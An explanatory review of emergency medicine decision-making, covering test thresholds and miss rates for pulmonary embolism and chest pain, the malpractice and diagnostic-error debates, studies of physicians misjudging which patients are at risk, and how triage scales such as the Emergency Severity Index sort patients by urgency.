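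The French PROPER trial tested this. In its protocol, *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (2015) explain that emergency physicians investigate embolism too often because they fear missing it. Fourteen emergency departments each used PERC for one period and followed their usual practice for another, in random order. The trial enrolled 1,916 patients whose physicians thought an embolism unlikely, and its results appear in *Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events* (2018).

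| Outcome | PERC | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Embolism found at the first visit | 14 (1.5%) | 26 (2.7%) |
| Embolism missed and found within three months | 1 (0.1%) | 0 |
| CT scan of the lung arteries | 13% | 23% |

The upper limit of the confidence interval for the difference in missed embolisms was 0.8%, well below the 1.5% that the researchers had decided to tolerate. Patients in the PERC periods also left the department about half an hour sooner, and fewer were admitted. However, the trial lost 167 patients before the end, and with so few events, even one or two misses among them would have mattered. The patients were also at very low risk to begin with, since only 2.7% of those who had the usual work-up had an embolism. The trial therefore provides little evidence about hospitals where physicians call a patient "low risk" more loosely.

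In the first row of the table, physicians using PERC found 12 fewer embolisms, yet only one patient came back with one. The difference could be due to chance, as it narrowly missed statistical significance. It could also mean that many of the extra clots would have done no harm undetected. *When a test is too good*, a BMJ analysis, argues this for the United States as a whole. Diagnoses of pulmonary embolism rose by 80% between 1998 and 2006, after CT scans of the lung arteries came into use, but deaths from it hardly fell and complications from blood thinners increased substantially. If some clots do not need treatment, the benefit B is smaller than the usual figure and the test threshold should be higher. Halving B in the illustrative example raises the threshold from 1.7% to 3.3%.

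The *2026 AHA/ACC/ACCP/ACEP/CHEST/SCAI/SHM/SIR/SVM/SVN Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager, 2026) gives 2% as the accepted failure rate for tools that rule out embolism. Patients whose estimated probability of embolism is below 15% and who meet all eight PERC criteria need no further testing. The guideline also raises the D-dimer cut-off for older patients. *Top Take-Home Messages for the Emergency Physician* (de Wit, 2026) gives the formula as age × 10, so the cut-off for a 75-year-old is 750 micrograms per litre instead of the standard 500. In one study of patients over 50, 0.3% of those whose results fell between the standard and age-adjusted cut-offs had a clot in the next three months.

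### Why a rule that misses patients can be right

As Kline and colleagues expected, some physicians will not accept a rule that they know will miss a potentially fatal disease. But testing everyone also harms people. In the illustrative example above, giving the imaginary test to all 1,666 very-low-risk patients would have found 13 or 14 of the 15 clots and prevented about 2.7 deaths, but the false alarms and the test itself would have done harm equivalent to about five deaths. With a safer test or a more valuable treatment, testing could do more good than harm, so the case for PERC depends on the real harms of D-dimer tests, scans and blood thinners.

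Testing would not eliminate misses either. Kline and colleagues point out that the 1% miss rate is about the same as the rate after a negative D-dimer test or a negative CT scan. *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability* shows that when physicians strongly suspect an embolism, a negative scan does not rule one out, even together with a negative D-dimer.

Missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests or treatment also harm different people, and the harm from a missed diagnosis is much easier to see. A patient who dies of a missed clot can be identified, and the physician may hear about the death. Few patients harmed by a needless scan or blood thinner can trace the harm to a decision made on one shift.

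"Miss rate" can mean the share of sick patients whom a rule fails to flag or the share of cleared patients who turn out to be sick, and a rule can look safe by one measure and unsafe by the other. Standards for sending patients home normally use the second measure. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* reports on software that questions chest-pain patients and calculates their risk scores. Depending on the score, 3% to 9% of patients who went on to have a major cardiac event would have been misclassified. But among patients classed as low risk, two of the four scores had miss rates of 0.70% and 0.96%, which meet the usual standard of under 1%. These rates are based on two and four missed patients, and the researchers warn that the true rates could be above the standard.

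### How many misses physicians accept in chest pain

For chest pain, the 2018 policy of the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) puts the acceptable miss rate at 1% to 2% for major cardiac events within 30 days, and asserts that "the majority of patients and providers would agree". *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home* (Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of clinicians at a 2018 conference in Las Vegas, shortly before the policy came out. The survey asked what chance of a missed event they would accept before they stopped investigating and sent home a fit person of 50 to 60 with symptoms of a possible heart attack. The table shows the 509 answers and the error-cost ratio each implies under the two-action formula.

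| Highest acceptable chance of a missed event | Clinicians | Implied error-cost ratio (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 14% | 10,000:1 |
| 0.1% | 33% | 1,000:1 |
| 0.25% | 10% | 400:1 |
| 0.5% | 13% | 200:1 |
| 1% | 23% | 100:1 |
| 2% | 6% | 50:1 |
| 4% | under 1% | 25:1 |

Almost half of respondents (47%) would accept a miss rate of no more than 0.1%, and only 29% chose the 1% to 2% that ACEP thought most people would agree on. The implied ratios assume that further investigation would prevent the event, an assumption that favors investigation. The respondents were volunteers at a conference, and Weinstock and colleagues suspect that some understood "major adverse cardiac event" differently. The term can include a planned operation to open an artery, which doesn't necessarily mean anything went wrong.

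*What Is the Acceptable Miss Rate for a Major Adverse Cardiac Event* (Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues, 2022) repeated the question at the 2021 conference, about three years after the ACEP policy came out. Half of the respondents still accepted no more than 0.1%, and 31% accepted 1% to 2%. Only 126 of the 2,187 online attendees answered, and fewer of the respondents worked in the United States than in 2018. The survey therefore can't rule out a modest change, but it shows no sign of one.

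A physician who insists on a miss rate of 0.1% cannot send patients home based on the standard scores. The HEART score gives points for the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. Weinstock and colleagues report that major cardiac events occurred in 0.8% of patients it rated as low risk in North American studies and 1.7% in a Dutch one. With two troponin tests, and counting only heart attacks and deaths, the rate is 0.4%. All three rates would be acceptable under the ACEP policy, and all but the Dutch one would meet the 1% limit that Gulati and colleagues set for low risk.

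Hospital admission has risks too. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that one in 164 admitted patients, about 0.6%, suffers a preventable harm that contributes to death. That figure covers all admissions, including people much sicker than a fit 55-year-old with normal tests, so it probably overstates the danger to this patient. But even if admission removed the whole of a 0.1% risk and every missed event were fatal, the estimate would have to be six times too high for this patient before the two risks were equal.

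As a rule of thumb, Helman and Helman (2025), in *How EM Experts Think Part 2*, advise physicians not to test for a dangerous condition at a pretest probability of 2% or less, to test at 10% or more, and to share the decision with the patient in between. They base the lower figure on the pulmonary embolism research. Applying it to every dangerous condition is hard to justify, because the 1.8% in that research came from the accuracy and harms of one set of tests and the benefits of one treatment. A condition with a safer test and a more effective treatment should have a lower threshold. For heart attacks, *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* cites a separate analysis by Kline's group, which concluded that a 2% miss rate might be acceptable given the harms of further testing.

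### Lawsuits and other reasons for caution

Many physicians say they would set a higher threshold if they were not afraid of being sued. Brooker, Hastings and colleagues (2015), in *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates*, had research assistants question emergency physicians just as they decided to admit a patient with a possible heart attack. In 29% of the 259 cases, physicians said they would not have admitted the patient if there had been an accepted miss rate of 1% to 2%. The figure was 30% if there had been no legal risk. The similar figures suggest that physicians would value an agreed miss rate largely as legal protection. However, the questions were hypothetical, and physicians may have found it easier to blame the law than their own caution.

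Admission records also suggest that malpractice risk influences physicians' decisions. Quinn, Chung and Kim (2023), in *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain*, studied 1.16 million US visits for low-risk chest pain between 2008 and 2017, of which 16.6% led to admission. Within states over time, one more paid malpractice claim per 100,000 residents was associated with a rise of 3.7 percentage points in the admission rate. There was no such association for confirmed heart attacks, where physicians have little choice about admission. This makes a general change in hospital practice a less likely explanation, although other local changes could still have raised both claims and cautious admissions.

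Changing the law seems to do much less. Between 2003 and 2005, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina began requiring patients who sued over emergency care to prove gross negligence. In *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*, Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues (2014) found no fall in CT or MRI scans or in admissions in any of the three states, and charges per visit fell only in Georgia, by 3.6%. Quinn and colleagues reply that legal reforms are a poor measure of how much legal risk physicians feel they face, and that claims rates may respond to a new law only after a delay. Both findings could be true if physicians react to lawsuits they hear about and pay little attention to the legal standard.

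Emergency clinicians fear harming patients as well as being sued. *Perspectives of Emergency Clinicians About Medical Errors Resulting in Patient Harm* (Ostrovsky, Novack and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 1,100 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts, who rated their fear of making a mistake that harms a patient at 4.40 on a scale from 1 to 6, and their fear of making one that leads to a lawsuit at 3.40. Clinicians who had more of one fear tended to have more of the other. In *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a 2026 survey, emergency physicians in Türkiye reported ordering more scans, tests and consultations to protect themselves. Such reports can't separate the two motives, because the same scan protects both the patient and the physician.

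A physician's threshold can also move with recent experience, even when nothing about the patients, the tests or the law has changed. Helman and Helman describe a "vigilance pendulum", in which a physician who misses an embolism orders D-dimer tests and scans more freely for a while, then relaxes after a run of negative results until the next miss. They think the swings get smaller over a career.

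### The objection that thresholds hide value judgements

A threshold such as 1.8% depends on judgements about how bad a bleed, a cancer or a death is, and on estimates of harms that researchers have barely measured. In *Testing Low-Risk Patients for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism*, Lessler, Isserman and colleagues (2010) used a separate decision model and arrived at an average threshold of 1.4%. Five inputs affected the result most: major bleeding caused by blood thinners, deaths from kidney failure caused by contrast dye, cancer caused by CT scans, and deaths from embolism with and without treatment. There was little research on any of them in low-risk patients. The difference between 1.4% and 1.8% is small but matters, because the upper end of the confidence interval for PERC in the 13-hospital study, 1.6%, lies between the two.

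The classic formula also omits the patient's values, so Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease. A patient who minds bleeding twice as much as the standard calculation assumes should have a treatment threshold twice as high.

Physicians' own thresholds often differ from calculated ones, sometimes in ways that leave more disease untreated. De Rooij and colleagues report that calculated thresholds for treating tuberculosis are around a 2% to 3% probability of disease, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that physicians feel worse about a death caused by needless treatment than about one caused by untreated disease. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. With chest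 pain, regret seems to lower the threshold, because the physician might regret sending the patient home.

Thresholds can also be hard to apply in practice. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that physicians estimate individual patients' risks inaccurately and that the thresholds they name do not match the ones they act on. A correct threshold is of little use to a physician who can't tell which side of it a patient is on. PERC avoids part of this problem by requiring eight plain facts and only a rough estimate, and the estimates in the 13-hospital study at least ranked patients correctly.

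An unstated threshold hides more than a stated one, which answers the main objection. A physician who sends a patient home has accepted some risk, even if nobody has written it down. Researchers can work out that risk from a series of decisions, as they did with the tuberculosis cases and can do with a language model's advice. An unstated threshold depends on the same guesses about bleeding and radiation, and also on the physician's last bad outcome and fear of being sued, and nobody can check any of these. The 1.8% figure was open to correction because its method was published, so Lessler and colleagues could vary the assumptions, see how much the result changed and name the five harms that most need better data.

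This reply doesn't justify treating the published number as exact. Between about 1% and 3%, the uncertainty about the harms is as large as the differences between patients. In that range, a patient's view of a scan or a night in hospital can reasonably decide whether to continue testing.

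## How often emergencies are missed and tests are wasted

Physicians who follow the worst-first principle still send home some patients who have an emergency, and they test many who don't. Missed emergencies and wasted tests are both hard to count. A physician may never hear about a missed emergency, and a negative test does not by itself show that the physician was wrong to order it.

### Missed heart attacks

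Emergency physicians have long learned that they miss about 2% of heart attacks. The figure comes from *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department* (2000), in which Pope and colleagues followed 10,689 patients with symptoms of a possible heart attack. According to *Stress Tests Part 1*, a review on the emergency medicine blog First10EM, physicians sent home 19 patients who had had a heart attack. Those 19 were about 2% of the heart attacks in the study, but fewer than 0.2% of the patients. Another 22 patients went home with unstable angina.

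Patients whose heart attack was missed died about as often as those whose heart attack was caught (10.5% against 9.7%), and First10EM treats the two rates as identical. But the missed group had only 19 patients, two of whom died. The confidence interval runs from about a third of the usual risk to four times that risk, so the study can't show whether missing a heart attack increased the risk of death.

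Later studies give similar rates. Five studies pooled by First10EM recorded a total of five heart attacks among 2,247 patients in the one to six months after negative emergency tests. In an insurance database covering more than 421,000 patients with chest pain, 0.11% were readmitted with a heart attack within a week. These records leave out anyone who died at home, but the true rate would have to be many times higher to reach the 1% to 2% that the emergency physicians' college considers acceptable.

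### The dispute over misdiagnosis

Emergency physicians miss few heart attacks, because an ECG and repeated troponin tests detect most of them. *Diagnostic errors in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues, 2022), a review of 279 studies for a US government agency, found much higher error rates for other conditions. On average, physicians missed 1.5% of heart attacks, 17% of strokes and 56% of spinal abscesses, which are infections that can press on the spinal cord. They missed 4% of strokes in patients who came in with weakness, but 40% in patients who came in dizzy. Dizziness usually has a harmless cause, and tests can find a stroke only if the physician thinks to look for one. In one study, the share of heart attacks missed ranged from 0% to 29% across hospitals.

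Most of these disease-specific rates come from American studies. The review became controversial for its overall estimates, which rest on three studies from Canada, Spain and Switzerland with a total of 1,758 patients. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error and that 0.3% lead to preventable disability or death, including 0.2% that lead to death. Applied to 130 million US visits a year, these rates give 7.4 million errors and about 371,000 people seriously harmed, of whom 250,000 die.

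Ten emergency medicine organisations objected to the review in a joint letter. In AAEM's *AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, they wrote that it disparages their specialty and draws wrong conclusions. Chief Healthcare Executive quotes their complaint that Spain had no specialist training in emergency medicine until 2011 and that Switzerland still has none.

Their most serious objection is that the 0.2% death rate comes from one death among 503 Canadian patients, according to ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the emergency physicians' college. All 503 were from the high-acuity areas of their departments. The patient who died had chest pain and a raised troponin level, so the emergency physicians called a cardiologist, but the cause was an aortic dissection. A 95% confidence interval for one death in 503 runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, which across 130 million visits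 is about 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year.

In a letter quoted in Freeman's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, the reviewers replied that they had checked the 0.2% against other evidence. They cited two independent studies that put the rate of death from diagnostic error at 0.2% to 0.3%. They added that a rate of 0.2% would mean that diagnostic error causes 6.7% of deaths associated with emergency departments, which is within the range that autopsy studies find. But if deaths from diagnostic error follow 0.2% of visits and make up 6.7% of all deaths associated with emergency departments, then about 3% of visits must end in death. That would be 3.9 million deaths a year, more than the United States records from all causes. A death rate of 3% is plausible for patients in a high-acuity area, but not for all emergency department patients.

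Becker's Hospital Review reports a cruder check by Dr Bivens, a physician, who calculated that a department with 25,000 visits a year would have 50 deaths from misdiagnosis and thought that number was too high. Physicians' impressions are weak evidence when feedback is so rare, but staff would probably notice nearly one such death a week.

The disease-specific rates are therefore much better supported than the national death toll, which could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Emergency physician Susan Peterson, one of the reviewers, called the lack of American studies "a huge gap in the literature" (Advisory Board, 2022). Researchers have since begun to fill it with insurance claims. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* uses records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to look for possible errors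 before emergency hospital stays. These records cover enough people to study rare conditions, but they don't show what the physician saw at the earlier visit.

The overall error rate is also a poor measure of worst-first practice. The US National Academies define diagnostic error as failing to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem or to communicate that explanation (Mahajan, 2024, *From diagnostic errors to diagnostic excellence in emergency care*). Read strictly, this definition could count the case of the woman who went home with "chest pain not yet diagnosed" as an error, even though her physician had done what worst-first practice requires. The share of dangerous conditions that physicians miss is a fairer measure.

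### Scans that find nothing

Most scans for pulmonary embolism find no clot. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, studied 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients between 2000 and 2009. Physicians ordered a chest CT scan with contrast at 3.8% of the visits, and 6.9% of the scans led to a diagnosis of embolism.

The other 93% were not all wasted. If it is right to scan patients with a 2% chance of a clot, physicians should expect 49 negative scans for every positive one at that threshold. Whether scans followed guidelines is a better measure of waste. Abaluck and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of the scans at 11 US departments could have been avoided if physicians had followed national guidance.

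Physicians often order scans even when they know the guidance advises against them. The Canadian CT Head Rule uses seven criteria to identify which patients with a minor head injury need a scan, and it caught every important brain injury when researchers validated it. *Understanding the Canadian adult CT head rule trial* (Curran, Brehaut and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which hospitals tried to get physicians to use the rule by giving them an hour of teaching and making them complete a reminder form before each scan. The share of patients scanned rose from 62.8% to 76.2%, while at comparison hospitals it rose from 67.5% to 74.1%. Physicians ordered a scan against the rule's advice in roughly one case in six. The same teaching and reminders had reduced neck imaging in the same departments from 61.7% to 53.3%, so the approach can work.

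Curran and colleagues interviewed eight of the 150 physicians involved to find out why it had failed for head injuries. Nearly all thought the evidence for the rule was strong, but some forgot the criteria when busy or found one of them vague, such as what counts as a dangerous way to be injured. Others gave in to anxious patients or overrode the rule when a case worried them. One sometimes arrived at the bedside to find that the patient had already had a scan. Scanners were available around the clock, and physicians disagreed about whether a scan slowed the department down or helped free a bed. Three said they worried about missing an injury. Eight volunteers' recollections of a past trial can't show which reason mattered most, but few of these reasons were considered judgements that the patient was at high risk.

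### A wrong threshold or a wrong ranking

A department may order too many tests because its test threshold is too low, so it tests patients whose risk does not justify testing. Alternatively, its physicians may misjudge which patients are at high risk, in which case they will test some patients unnecessarily and fail to test others who need it.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who might be having a heart attack, 100 have a 15% risk and 900 have a 1% risk, so 24 are having one. Testing is worthwhile when a patient's risk is above 2%.

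| Who gets the test | High-risk patients tested | Low-risk patients tested | Total tests | Heart attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients ranked correctly | 100 | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| Patients ranked badly | 60 | 300 | 360 | 12 |
| Ranked badly, with a lower threshold | 80 | 600 | 680 | 18 |
| Ranked badly, with a higher threshold | 20 | 100 | 120 | 4 |

With the bad ranking, 3.3% of tests find a heart attack. This average looks acceptable because it is above the 2% threshold, but 300 of the 360 tests are not worthwhile and 40 high-risk patients are not tested. Lowering the threshold finds six more heart attacks but requires 320 more tests, and it still leaves 20 high-risk patients untested. Raising the threshold reduces testing but misses most of the heart attacks. Only a better ranking finds more heart attacks with fewer tests.

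### Comparing physicians' choices with a model's predictions

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer looked for ranking errors in doctors' decisions to send emergency patients for either of two heart tests. A stress test records how the heart responds to exertion, and cardiac catheterisation shows the coronary arteries on X-ray. They used records of emergency visits to a large US academic hospital and repeated the main analysis in national Medicare claims. They counted a test as useful if the patient went on to have an artery opened or bypassed.

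They trained a machine-learning model to predict how likely a test was to be useful, based on what was in the patient's record at the time of the visit. They then ranked patients outside the training data by predicted risk and compared the ranking with the physicians' choices.

A physician who disagrees with the model may know something that isn't in the record, such as how ill the patient looks. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could check this for tested patients by looking at their results. If physicians had seen signs of danger in the patients they tested whom the model rated low-risk, many of those tests should have found disease, but few did. Testing seemed worth its cost on average, but testing the lowest-risk patients cost far more per year of life gained than health economists usually accept.

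Untested patients are harder to judge because they have no test result, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to them over the next 30 days. They excluded patients whose age or other illnesses might have justified not testing. Heart attacks, other serious cardiac events and deaths were common enough among the remaining high-risk patients that clinical guidelines would have supported testing.

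Even so, a patient who dies without a test might have died with one. The researchers therefore compared shifts that test more with shifts that test less, since patients do not choose a shift for its testing habits. High-risk patients who arrived during high-testing shifts had more tests and were less likely to die. Across all patients, however, extra testing made no clear difference to health. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that it could safely test less, and would then withhold tests from the patients who benefit.

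Mullainathan and Obermeyer concluded that physicians test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Payment for each test or fear of lawsuits could explain overtesting, and pressure to save money could explain undertesting, but it is hard to see how incentives alone would cause both in the same department. The researchers suggest that physicians use too simple a picture of risk. The model that best predicted physicians' choices used far fewer variables than were needed to predict patients' actual risk. Physicians also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms, especially chest pain. A worst-first list organised by complaint could encourage this, because physicians may never consider the heart when a patient does not complain of chest pain.

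The evidence is stronger for over-testing than for under-testing. Shifts that test more may also differ in other ways, such as how closely staff watch their patients, and this could account for some of the lives saved. The model learned only from patients whom physicians had chosen to test, so its predictions for untested patients are less certain. Cardiologists also sometimes open arteries that would not have caused a heart attack.

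### Ranking errors in scans for pulmonary embolism

Abaluck and colleagues used a different method to separate thresholds from rankings. They assumed that a physician orders a scan when the estimated chance of a positive result exceeds that physician's own threshold. Physicians who scanned more found fewer clots per scan, which suggests that their thresholds were lower. If they had scanned more only because their patients were sicker, they would have found at least as many clots per scan. The researchers estimated each threshold from the scans of patients the physician had barely decided to test.

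To find ranking errors, they compared how strongly each fact about a patient affected the decision to scan with how well it predicted a positive result. The raw figures for four groups already suggest that the two differ.

| Group | Scanned, in the group and outside it | Positive scans, in the group and outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay in the past 30 days | 4.7% and 3.8% | 19.8% and 6.6% |
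| Prostate cancer | 3.7% and 3.8% | 10.2% and 6.8% |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 4.7% and 3.6% | 5.2% and 7.4% |
| Black patients | 3.1% and 3.9% | 8.5% and 6.8% |

The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' other conditions and physicians' thresholds. Physicians reacted strongly to conditions that cause breathlessness or chest pain, but too little to risks in the patient's history.

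Abaluck and colleagues also concluded that 84% of physicians scan too much, but this depends heavily on their assumptions. They estimated that physicians should scan when the chance of a positive result is at least 6.2%, and that the average physician's threshold is 5.6%. Both figures include false positives. If 4% of patients without a clot have a positive scan, as the researchers assume, the thresholds correspond to about a 2.8% and a 2.0% chance of a real clot. The average physician was close to the 1.8% threshold that Kline's group had published. The 4% figure comes from a single study. If there were no false positives, only 10% of physicians would be scanning too much.

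The researchers then simulated what would happen if physicians corrected one error at a time. The table shows the results for the patients in their sample at the 4% false-positive rate.

| | Actual decisions | No physician's threshold too low | Risk factors weighted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 71,314 | 35,140 | 79,734 |
| Scans that were positive | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.6% |
| Net benefit | $13.5 million | $21.4 million | $41.6 million |

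Raising the low thresholds halves the number of scans but gives up about a fifth of the medical benefit, because some of the cancelled scans would have found clots. Correcting the weights adds scans, yet the gain is about three and a half times as large. This comparison assumes that a life is worth $1 million, but the finding that physicians misjudge who is at risk doesn't depend on that assumption.

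It does not contradict Kline and colleagues' finding that physicians' estimates ranked patients well, because that finding covered only patients who had a test. Physicians can also rank patients well overall and still underestimate the risk for particular groups.

The claims data leave out most of what a physician sees at the bedside, including pulse, oxygen level and how ill the patient looks. Abaluck and colleagues had to assume that this missing information was equally informative for all kinds of patients. If physicians could more easily rule out a clot by examination in patients who had recently been in hospital, part of the apparent error would be good judgement. The researchers also could not see clots in patients who were not scanned, although they cite an estimate from autopsies that about half of all embolisms go undiagnosed.

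An agreed miss rate or protection from lawsuits can change how many patients physicians test, but neither helps them recognise who is at risk. The right remedy depends on why physicians give too little weight to a patient's history, and the claims can't show why. Faster access to records would help a physician who never learned that the patient had left hospital two weeks earlier. A better risk score might help one who knew but thought it unimportant, since the popular scores count recent surgery but not most other hospital stays.

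## Triage: sorting patients by urgency, by nurses and by software

Emergency departments first rank patients by risk at triage, where a nurse has a few minutes to decide who goes straight to a treatment room and who can wait. A triage nurse who misjudges one patient's risk also changes how long other patients wait, whereas a physician's misjudgment mostly affects the patient being treated.

### The Emergency Severity Index

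The Emergency Severity Index is a five-level triage scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), which sets out the current fifth version, 94% of US emergency departments use the index. The nurse asks four questions in order and can stop as soon as an answer shows that the patient is in danger.

| Question | What counts | Result |
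|---|---|---|
| A. Does the patient need a life-saving intervention now? | Help with breathing, a shock to the heart, a blood transfusion, or a drug such as adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction | Yes: level 1 |
| B. Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? | A possible threat to life, limb, sight or an organ, or symptoms of a condition that needs treatment quickly | Yes: level 2 |
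| C. How many kinds of resource will the patient need? | Laboratory tests, imaging, fluids into a vein, injected drugs, a specialist's opinion or a procedure | Two or more: level 3; one: level 4; none: level 5 |
| D. Are the vital signs high-risk? | For an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92% | Yes: reconsider, and perhaps choose a more urgent level |

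For question C, the nurse counts kinds of resource, so three blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Tablets, splints and crutches do not count as resources. Tests do not count as life-saving interventions, so a stable patient who needs an immediate brain scan for a stroke is at level 2.

Suppose a 66-year-old man walks in after three days of cough and fever. He is alert and talks in full sentences, so the nurse answers no to question A. He isn't confused, his pain is mild and nothing in his story suggests an emergency, so the answer to question B is also no. He will probably need blood tests and a chest X-ray, which puts him at level 3. But his pulse is 108, he is breathing 24 times a minute and his oxygen saturation is 91%, so the nurse reconsiders his level at question D. If he has had lung disease for years, 91% may be normal for him. If not, he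 may have pneumonia that is getting worse, and the nurse should move him to level 2. The 58-year-old woman with a tight chest reaches level 2 sooner, at question B, because she may be having a heart attack.

The index follows the worst-first principle, since the nurse asks about danger before anything else. But the lower three levels mainly describe how much work a patient will require, and a patient who needs many tests may be in little danger.

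The fifth version dropped two questions from step B. Nurses in crowded departments had tended to score patients according to how many beds were free, and the Emergency Nurses Association wants the score to describe only the patient. It also warns that colleagues sometimes press nurses to lower a score because the department is full. If nurses gave in, managers would undercount the urgent patients waiting just when they most needed an accurate count.

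In the Manchester Triage System, which is common in Britain and other parts of Europe, the nurse uses the patient's symptom to pick one of about 50 flow charts, such as the one for chest pain. The nurse then works down a list of warning signs from the most urgent to the least. The first sign that applies decides the category, and each category has a target time for seeing a physician, unlike in the Emergency Severity Index. Nurses using the flow charts do not have to predict which tests a physician will order, but the result depends on choosing the right chart. Croskerry's patient with blurred vision from methanol poisoning could easily end up on a chart for eye problems.

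### How often nurses misjudge urgency

The largest study of the index is *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). It covered 5.3 million adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to 21 emergency departments in the Kaiser Permanente health system in northern California, where nurses were using the fourth version.

The researchers first defined a correct score. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses ranked treatments by how critically ill a patient must be to need them. Software then compared each patient's triage level with the care that followed. A patient at level 3 who later needed one of the most critical treatments counted as under-triaged. A patient at level 2 or 3 who used fewer than two kinds of resource counted as over-triaged. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the software's classification agreed with it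 96% of the time.

| Result | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Over-triaged | 28.9% |
| Over-triaged and needed no resources at all | 7.0% |
| Under-triaged | 3.3% |
| Under-triaged by a margin the researchers considered meaningful | 1.1% |

Nurses overestimated urgency, the safer error, nearly nine times as often as they underestimated it, but they still gave level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who needed a critical treatment. The rest were at level 3 or a less urgent level, including some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs and some patients with septic shock who needed a breathing tube. Judging from the figures, only about one in nine patients at levels 1 and 2 needed a critical treatment.

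Sax and colleagues' definition of over-triage relies on hindsight. A nurse might give level 2 to a patient with a sudden severe headache, and a single scan might then rule out bleeding around the brain. The software counts that score as an error because the patient used only one kind of resource, although the nurse did what worst-first practice requires. The 28.9% over-triage rate therefore includes some justified caution. The under-triage figure misses patients whose emergencies nobody recognised, because they got no critical treatment and so look correctly triaged. Some patients also deteriorated after triage in ways that no nurse could have foreseen.

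Some of the errors look preventable. In about half of the cases where a level 3 patient turned out to need a drug from the second most critical group, that drug was concentrated glucose, which treats dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of these patients were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. Sax and colleagues suggest that automatically flagging such patients could help. Under-triage was 18.5% more likely for Black patients than for White patients after adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses and hospital, and 41% more likely for Black men than for White women. The rate of under-triage varied threefold between hospitals.

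Triage is less accurate for children. The same group's *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), which covers more than a million visits, reports that nurses over-triaged 58.5% of children and under-triaged 7.4%.

A follow-up study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), tested whether under-triage delays care. It covered 5,929 patients from the same hospitals who had one of three can't-miss diagnoses, and compared those whom nurses had under-triaged with those they had scored correctly. The table shows median times from arrival, adjusted for differences between the patients.

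| Condition and step | Correctly triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain: order for a head CT scan | 12.8 minutes | 15.2 minutes |
| Bleeding around the brain: order for a drug to lower blood pressure | 85.0 minutes | 118.3 minutes |
| Aortic dissection: order for a chest CT scan | 37.2 minutes | 46.1 minutes |
| Aortic dissection: order for a drug to slow the heart | 30.7 minutes | 48.3 minutes |
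| Aortic dissection: total time in the department | 295 minutes | 359 minutes |

For heart attacks with ST-segment elevation, the differences were under a minute. These hospitals record an ECG for patients with possible heart attacks within minutes of arrival, whatever their triage score, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on their place in the queue.

The researchers measured delays, not deaths. They cite estimates that 0.5% to 2% of patients with a dissection close to the heart die in each hour after symptoms start, so an extra 64 minutes could matter a great deal. Under-triage probably did not cause all of the delay. Only 48% of the patients with a dissection came in with chest pain, and a dissection with unusual symptoms is harder for both the nurse and the physician to recognise. The study also covers only patients whose condition the department diagnosed, so it leaves out anyone who was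 sent home with the wrong diagnosis partly because of under-triage.

### Why over-triage is not harmless

When a nurse over-triages a patient, much of the harm falls on a sicker patient in the waiting room, whereas most of the harm from a needless scan falls on the patient who has it.

Suppose ten patients are waiting. One belongs at level 2 and nine belong at level 3. A man with an aortic dissection arrives, and he also belongs at level 2. A treatment room opens every ten minutes, starting ten minutes from now. Staff take patients in order of level and, within a level, in order of arrival.

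| How the nurse rates the patients | Patients ahead of the man | His wait |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone correctly | 1 | 20 minutes |
| Three of the level 3 patients as level 2 | 4 | 50 minutes |
| Six of the level 3 patients as level 2 | 7 | 80 minutes |
| All nine level 3 patients as level 2 | 10 | 110 minutes |
| The man as level 3, and everyone else correctly | 10 | 110 minutes |

Each over-triaged patient ahead of the man adds ten minutes to his wait. Over-triaging all nine delays him as much as under-triaging him would, because a department that rates everyone urgent sees patients in order of arrival.

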